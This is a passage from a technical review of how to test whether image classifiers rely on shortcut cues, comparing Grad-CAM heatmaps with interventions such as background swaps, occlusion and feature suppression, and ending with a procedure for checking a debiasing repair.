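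Gradient methods can work well when the cue is simple and obvious. *Cluster Paths* (2025) planted coloured squares in pictures of animals. Four heatmap methods put almost all the brightness inside the square when its colour predicted the class (red and blue), but spread the brightness out when it didn't (green and cyan). In this test, the maps distinguished a cue that the network used from a similar one that it didn't.

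### When the cue is missing from the image

The most favourable result for Grad-CAM comes from Birchfield's textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (September 2026). Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 images of each. He then trained a second network on the same images after adding a white square, 5 pixels wide, to the top left corner of every automobile image. The table shows how often each method's brightest point fell inside the square's position.

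| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | clean | 86.5% | – | – |
| Trained without markers | marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers | marked | 98.0% | 100% | 96% |
| Trained with markers | clean | 63.0% | 92% | 56% |

On marked images, Grad-CAM separated the two networks perfectly. This result, though from only one pair of networks, is strong evidence that Grad-CAM can find a small, isolated cue.

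The 92% on clean images is harder to interpret. Birchfield counts it in Grad-CAM's favour because the map exposed the network's shortcut even when the marker was absent. He suggests that averaging the gradients over each channel removes pixel-level noise, which makes Grad-CAM more trustworthy than the plain gradient here. Another interpretation is that the map is wrong about these images, because it highlights a corner that contains only an ordinary part of the photograph. A reader would learn something true about the network but could be misled about what caused the particular prediction.

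Both readings may be partly right. The network may have learned that a missing marker suggests a cat, in which case the empty corner affects the output. Alternatively, the corner may contribute very little, but slightly more than any other cell, since the position of the brightest point doesn't show how bright it is. Replacing the corner with a piece of another clean photograph wouldn't settle the question, because the marker would still be missing. Comparing the map's raw values on clean and marked images would at least show whether the peak is faint. A figure for the first network on clean images would also help, by showing whether its maps peak in the same corner.

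In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) got the opposite result in a similar experiment. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, but not cows, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18. The network then often mistook sheep for cows when the square was absent. A Grad-CAM map of one of these mistakes mostly highlighted the sheep. They consider this unsurprising, since the test image had no square to highlight. Their own method finds the training images that most influenced a prediction and maps the pixels responsible, which led them to the red square.

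One image is much weaker evidence than a whole test set, and the networks differed in architecture and training. Still, the two experiments show that maps of images without the cue can fail to reveal that a model relies on it, and can highlight the place where it usually appears. Checking whether a repair has removed a shortcut based on a tag or marker therefore requires maps of images that contain the tag or marker. This is less of a problem with Waterbirds, where every image has a background of land or water.

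A map may not highlight the cue even when the image contains it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a network can use a shortcut consistently without every map showing it. The paper therefore combines maps from many images, which revealed shortcuts that had hardly any effect on accuracy.

### Cues without a region of their own

Some bias attributes, such as the colour of a dog or the gender of a person in a portrait, have no region that a map could single out. Texture is another, since a network that uses the texture of a dog's coat and one that uses the dog's shape should both produce maps that are bright on the dog. Age can cause the same problem in medical images. Sun and colleagues give the example of a disease more common in older patients, which a network might learn to predict from general signs of ageing.

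Image noise is even harder to locate because it can cover the whole picture. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) cut a 20×20-pixel square from the top left corner of every image in six datasets and trained VGG-16 networks on these squares alone. Most of the squares showed nothing a person could recognise, but the networks still did better than chance. The clearest results come from two datasets with equal numbers of images in each class.

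| Dataset | Chance | Corner squares | Whole images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil-20 (objects on a turntable) | 5% | 27.8% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 6.7% | 17.7% | 70% |

Erukude suggests that the backgrounds carry traces of how the pictures were taken, such as slight differences in lighting or camera temperature. The object itself could carry similar traces, so the network could be using them even if the map was bright on the object. However, the experiment shows only that the information is available. The networks trained on whole images may not have used it, since the objects and faces are much easier to recognise.

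Another test in the thesis removed location information by shuffling all the pixels in each image. On Coil-20, a network trained on the shuffled images reached 20% accuracy, four times chance. The images are greyscale, so the network could use little more than how often each shade appeared.

The usual rescaling can hide a network's reliance on such a cue. Even a map whose values range only from 0.98 to 1.02 would have a bright area and a dark area after rescaling, although every location contributed almost equally. Without rescaling, the map would look evenly bright, which would at least be a warning.

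### Which repair looks best, and which works best

Planting a shortcut also lets researchers compare repairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted items of clothing onto photographs and trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer to recognise ten types of clothing. The shortcut they planted was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

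They then tried two kinds of repair, both using outlines of the clothing. One changes the training images, for example by also showing the network the clothing on a plain background. The other changes the training objective to reward maps that are bright on the clothing or penalise brightness elsewhere. The table gives the largest average gains, in percentage points, in accuracy when the cue no longer predicted the clothing and in the share of the map's brightness that fell on the clothing.

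| Kind of repair | Accuracy | Brightness on the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training images | up to 4.8 | smaller gains |
| Rewarding better maps | up to 1.6 | up to 14 |

Someone comparing the repairs by their maps would therefore have chosen the less effective kind. The researchers confirmed the difference by testing the networks on images that showed only the clothing or only the cue. Training on clothing with a plain background shifted the ResNet-18 towards the clothing most clearly when the cue was a square or a strongly linked background. It worked less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing and can't be cut away.

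Dembinsky and colleagues used six heatmap methods, not including Grad-CAM. The maps improved most for the plain gradient, which the team had used in training, and for closely related methods. Maps from SHAP and other methods that hide parts of the image improved less consistently. Researchers who debias a model by training with one kind of map should therefore at least test the result with an unrelated kind.

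Maps that looked better could be less faithful. When the researchers applied all their repairs together to the ResNet-18 whose square matched 95% of the time, accuracy improved and the maps moved to the clothing, but the maps' faithfulness scores fell. The researchers attribute this to the maps moving further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour did. The original maps were more faithful because they pointed to the square that the network was using.

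### What people conclude from the maps

Even if a map shows a shortcut, people may not act on it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. For the network that relied on the background, most said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet they did not reject this network as firmly as one trained on wrong labels, which they judged mainly by its predictions. A network with a shortcut is harder to catch from its predictions because they are often correct.

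Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Network with shortcut, not warned | Network with shortcut, warned |
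|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty network, but lowered the median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. A warning did not lower the median further. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty network.

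Neither study used Grad-CAM, whose smoother maps might be easier to read. Readers of a debiasing paper most resemble the participants who received a warning, because they know which shortcut to look for. But they usually see a few images that the authors chose, with a caption explaining what the maps are supposed to show, and neither study tested how much this influences judgement.

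## Confirming a map by changing the image or the network

A Grad-CAM map can suggest that a classifier relies on the background, but an intervention is needed to confirm it. Interventions also work on a patched system because they require only the combined output.

Li and colleagues used both a map and an intervention to find an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and heatmaps of a ResNet-50 were bright on it. To test whether the network relied on the watermark, the researchers added a similar transparent one to every validation image. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Maps of the original validation images could not have shown this, because none of the cartons in them had a watermark.

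### What to change and how to measure the effect

There are four common interventions:

- cover the bias region, for example with plain grey,
- replace the bias region with part of another image, as in a background swap,
- remove the object and leave the rest of the image,
- leave the image alone and suppress a feature inside the network.

In each case, the simplest measure is the average change in the probability of a fixed class:

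Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′) ],

where xᵢ is an image, xᵢ′ is its edited version, p is the probability of the class and N is the number of images. The edits should all go in the same direction, such as from urban to country backgrounds, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Averaging absolute changes avoids the cancellation, but then even a harmless edit gives a value above zero.

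Suppose an image shows an urban car on an urban background, and we replace the background with a forest road. The table gives invented values for the probability p that the classifier assigns to "urban". The last column is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| | Original image | Background swapped | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.587 |
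| Patch model | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.503 |
| Patched system | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.084 |

The deployed model changes its prediction to "country" and the patched system barely reacts. With two classes, the patched system's log-odds are the deployed model's minus the patch's, so they change by 1.587 − 1.503 = 0.084. The patch therefore reproduces about 95% of the deployed model's response to this swap. Calculating this figure takes only the outputs of the two networks, and a Grad-CAM map can't provide it.

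A result from one image is weak evidence, and measuring a small average change takes many images. If the change in probability varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 images has a standard error of 0.02, which is as large as the patched system's change in the example. With 1,600 images, the standard error falls to 0.005.

Counting changed predictions is less sensitive than measuring changes in log-odds, because a network can respond strongly to an edit without changing its prediction. Alavi trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, but one based on log-odds found all eight.

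The test also needs a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the bias attribute unchanged, such as replacing one forest road with another. Alavi first used minor pixel changes as the baseline, and the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos. Using placebos as the baseline removed these false alarms, but Alavi chose that baseline only after seeing the first results.

### Maps made from interventions

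Repeating an intervention across the image produces a map. The simplest version, called occlusion, slides a plain square over the image and records how much the class probability falls at each position. Moving a 64 by 64 pixel square 8 pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 441 runs of the network.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many areas at once. Their method starts from a random 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is shown or hidden with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to just over the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and darkens the hidden areas. The value of the map at pixel u is

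S(u) = (1/(Nq)) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(u),

where x is the image, Mᵢ is one of N random masks, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, f is the network's output and q is the average value of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler description that holds if each pixel is either fully shown or fully hidden: the value is the average prediction when that pixel is shown.

For example, suppose an image has only two regions, with these invented probabilities of "waterbird":

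| Bird | Water | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | 0.9 |
| shown | hidden | 0.6 |
| hidden | shown | 0.7 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.5 |

The bird gets (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75 and the water gets (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80, so the water matters slightly more. A region with no influence would get 0.675, the average over all masks, instead of zero, so one should subtract this average before interpreting the values.

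Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better) for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did better than Grad-CAM, but occlusion did slightly worse, so a map made from interventions is not necessarily more faithful. RISE maps can also be noisy, and their 7 by 7 starting grid is as coarse as a typical Grad-CAM map's.

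A RISE map is an average of outputs, so if f is the log-odds and both networks receive the same masked images, the patched system's map is exactly the deployed model's map minus the patch's. Someone without access to the deployed model's internals can therefore draw a map that includes the repair. This requires running both networks thousands of times per image, and the patch may respond unpredictably to masked images if it was trained only on whole ones.

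### Covered images and natural replacements

A common and sound objection to these tests is that covered images look unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change just because the image is strange. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that revealing an oval piece of an image on a plain canvas could lead a network to predict "balloon". The black patches in Poolpol and colleagues' breast scan test may have caused a similar problem.

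Replacing the region with something natural is the best way to keep the edited image close to the training data. The Waterbirds training set already contains landbirds pasted onto lakes, so if such a swap changes the output, the image's unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the only cause. A placebo swap, which pastes in another background of the same type, shows how much of the change comes from the pasting.

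Swapping a background and covering it measure different things. If an urban background adds 2.2 to the log-odds for "urban" and a country background subtracts 2.2, swapping one for the other changes the log-odds by 4.4, while covering either with a neutral grey changes them by only 2.2. A paper that tests a classifier by covering the background before a repair and swapping it afterwards could therefore make the repair look less effective than it is, and the reverse order would make it look more effective.

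Replacements can also fail to make the intended change. Alavi used an image generator to edit the backgrounds of bird and car photographs, but only 14–43% of the edits accepted by an automatic checker changed the type of background. With edits like these, any classifier would look robust. Edits that change the object have the opposite effect, because even a perfect classifier should respond to them. A person should therefore inspect a random sample of the edits before running the test.

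Instead of editing images, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that show a cue without the object it usually accompanies. The test's score is the chance that a network gives a random image of the class a higher class probability than a random one of these photographs, so 1 is perfect. Such cues strongly influenced all the tested networks trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. Using real photographs avoids unnatural images, but they differ from images of the class in many ways besides the missing object, so the test can't isolate the effect of one region as precisely as a swap.

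### A background swap on skin lesions

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) tested the same repair with both a background swap and Grad-CAM++ maps. Its networks distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions in close-up photographs, where the colour of the surrounding skin can act as a shortcut. For the repair, Attia and Mukherjee used heatmaps to outline the lesion in each training image, repainted the skin around it in synthetic tones from very light to dark brown, and trained a new network on the original and repainted images.

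They then repainted the skin in test images and compared the new network with one trained only on the originals.

| Measure | Original network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that changed with skin tone (150 lesions, six tones) | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| Average range of the melanoma probability across tones | 0.250 | 0.123 |
| Similarity of maps before and after a swap to dark skin (120 lesions) | 0.720 | 0.842 |
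| Share of the map's brightness on the lesion, unedited images | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The swaps show that the repaired network depends much less on the painted background. But in the bottom row, its maps have less brightness on the lesion than the original network's. Someone who compared only maps of ordinary images, as many debiasing papers do, would have concluded that the repair made the network rely more on the shortcut. Comparing each network's maps before and after the swap gave a better indication, but it required the swap, which is itself an intervention.

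The test probably favours the repaired network, because the swaps used the same kind of synthetic skin as its training images. A network trained with random backgrounds that did not imitate skin did just as well on swapped images (81.6% accuracy against 81.0%), so familiarity with these particular tones can't fully explain the result. But both networks had seen repainted images in training. The automatic outlines were also rough (their average intersection over union with dermatologists' outlines was 0.42), so some swaps may have altered the lesion.

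On 100 real photographs of darker skin, the repaired network was 66% accurate and the original was 64% accurate, not a meaningful difference. The repair made predictions more stable when the background changed, but there is little evidence yet that it helps patients with darker skin.

An earlier version of the repair filled the background with one flat colour. The resulting network reached 78.7% on ordinary test images but only 56.4% on swapped ones. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour had become a new shortcut. This is also a reason not to test a network with the fill it saw in training, since it may have learned to respond to the fill itself.

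### Suppressing features inside the network

Changing the network can test cues that are hard to cut out of an image. In the first worked example, setting the water channel to zero would lower the "waterbird" score from 2.5 to 1. Real networks rarely have one channel per cue, so researchers first have to find the combination of channels that represents the cue.

Vitry and colleagues split the features of each class into ten "concepts", each a combination of channels that tend to be active together. For every misclassified image, they compute one step that moves the features towards the correct answer, then check which concepts the step adds or removes. If the network misclassifies a waterbird over land, the bird's features are already present, and the step tends to add "sea". If it misclassifies a landbird over water, the step tends to remove "sea". A concept that is consistently added or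 removed in this way is a suspected source of bias.

To suppress the suspects, they subtract them from the network's features and rescale the result to its original length:

a′ = ( a − Σₖ uₖwₖ ) × ‖a‖ / ‖a − Σₖ uₖwₖ‖,

where a is the list of features for an image, wₖ is a suspect concept and uₖ is how strongly it is present. The rescaling strengthens whatever remains. In the worked example, the score would end at about 1.12 instead of 1, so part of the change would come from the stronger bird feature.

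As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Suspects suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% ± 4.0 | 43.7% ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% ± 4.1 | 45.4% ± 17.9 |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that the network was using the suspect concepts, since random suppression did not help. The image patches that most activated these concepts showed bamboo for landbirds and sea for waterbirds. The 10.4-point gain on CelebA is less convincing, because the results of random suppression varied widely. The CelebA concepts seemed to represent hair shape and length and correlated only weakly with gender. They may be one of several cues through which the network uses gender.

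The method needs enough misclassified images to identify the suspect concepts, and a concept can mix the shortcut with features that the task needs. The method also doesn't test a particular region of the image. Achara and colleagues come closer to testing a heatmap directly by changing individual cells of the feature maps.

In a patched system, suppressing a feature in only the deployed model is misleading. In the earlier example of a country car, the background added 2.2 to the deployed model's log-odds for "urban", the car subtracted 0.8, and the patch correctly removed the 2.2. If we suppress the background feature in the deployed model, the patch still subtracts 2.2, and the system's log-odds fall from −0.8 to −3.0. The probability of "urban" drops from 31% to 5%, so a correct repair appears to depend heavily on the background. Changing the image avoids this because the change reaches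 both networks.

### Comparing map overlap with measured sensitivity

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, checked whether Grad-CAM would rank networks in the same way as an intervention. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of each object. They added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, and measured how accuracy fell. Their measure is

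relative foreground sensitivity = (a_b − a_f) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_b is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_f is the accuracy with noise on the object and ā is the average of the two. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that background noise does more damage. Dividing by the largest gap possible at that average accuracy makes robust and fragile networks easier to compare. For instance, accuracies of 80% and 60% give 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33, while 96% and 90% give 0.06/0.14 ≈ 0.43, although the second gap is much smaller.

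All the networks classified at least 90% of clean images correctly, but their relative sensitivity to the object differed considerably. It was by far the lowest in ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny image changes designed to fool them). Yet the average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object outlines was similar across networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that such maps may not fully show what a network is sensitive to.

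This result matters for debiasing, where researchers use maps to compare two networks. If two networks can differ this much under noise and still have similar overlap scores, an unchanged score after a repair is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The result doesn't prove that the maps were wrong, because noise is unnatural too, and a network may be easily disturbed by noise in a region it hardly uses on clean images. The comparison also included vision transformers, for which Grad-CAM has no standard version.

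Maps and interventions agreed better in comparisons between classes. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) studied 15 classes with strong background cues, such as skis, snorkels and hockey pucks. They removed the object by painting it grey, covering it with a grey box, or covering it with a box filled from a neighbouring part of the image. With each method, a vision transformer still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time. Adding noise to the background often lowered accuracy more than adding it to the object, and the Grad-CAM maps overlapped less with the objects than they did in RIVAL10.

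All three measures therefore suggested heavier use of the background. However, the objects in *Hard ImageNet* are smaller, so even a map that covered the whole image would overlap less with them. *Corner Cases* (2025) links the strength of background cues in ImageNet to the size and position of the object. Testing only on large, centred objects could therefore underestimate reliance on a shortcut.

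### Testing every known shortcut

Weakening one shortcut can strengthen another, as some of the repairs on UrbanCars showed. Li and colleagues call this the "Whac-A-Mole" problem. Alavi found a similar pattern in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Training with varied backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was unusual, and training with varied watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was unusual.

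Worst-group accuracy did not show these losses, because it rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with varied backgrounds, to 85.8% with varied watermarks, and to 98.2% with both. A paper should therefore report the accuracy of every group.

A lower accuracy in one group doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies more on the other shortcut. In the earlier UrbanCars calculation, the background patch lowered the score from 2 to −0.9 when only the object was misleading. But swapping the object lowers the score by 5.8 both before the patch (from 7.8 to 2) and after it (from 4.9 to −0.9). The network therefore relies on the object as much as before, and the score fell only because the patch removed the background's support. Unlike group accuracy, a separate intervention on each cue can distinguish this from an increase in reliance.

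Testing every known cue doesn't rule out reliance on unknown ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a model can avoid all the shortcuts in a test without using meaningful features, and that removing known shortcuts can lead it to rely on others.

### A procedure for checking a repair

The steps below apply to a debiased model, and to a patched system if one uses the combined output throughout. Each comparison should include several training runs where possible.

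1. List every known bias attribute, including those the repair was not meant to address. Maps of the original model can suggest more, especially on images it gets wrong.
2. Measure accuracy for every combination of class and bias attributes, before and after the repair. A fall in worst-group accuracy counts against the repair, as does a loss in any group that exceeds the variation between runs.
3. For each bias attribute, prepare natural replacements that leave the object unchanged, along with placebo replacements. Inspect a random sample and discard the method of editing if it often damages the object or fails to change the attribute.
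4. Apply the replacements to the same images for the original and repaired models, and compare the average absolute changes in log-odds. If the repaired model still responds clearly more to the replacement than to the placebo, the shortcut remains, even if it is weaker. If it responds as much as the original model did, the repair has failed.
5. Check the attributes that the repair did not target. A larger response to any of them than before means that the repair has strengthened another shortcut.
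6. Replace the object and keep the background. The output should change substantially. If it doesn't, the model may have passed the earlier steps by becoming insensitive to everything.
7. Test the model on real photographs in which the usual link is broken. If the improvement appears only on edited images, the model may have learned to handle the edits.
8. Draw the maps last, on the original and edited images, with the same class and settings for both models. They can help locate a dependence that the interventions have found. If a map and a well-controlled intervention disagree about whether the output depends on a region, the intervention should decide.

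For a patched system, one should also record the outputs of the deployed model and the patch separately in steps 4 and 6. When the background changes, the patch's log-odds should change in the same direction as the deployed model's and by about the same amount. A clear difference in size or direction counts against the patch. When only the car changes, the patch's output should stay almost the same. If it changes noticeably, subtracting the patch's output removes evidence that the system needs.
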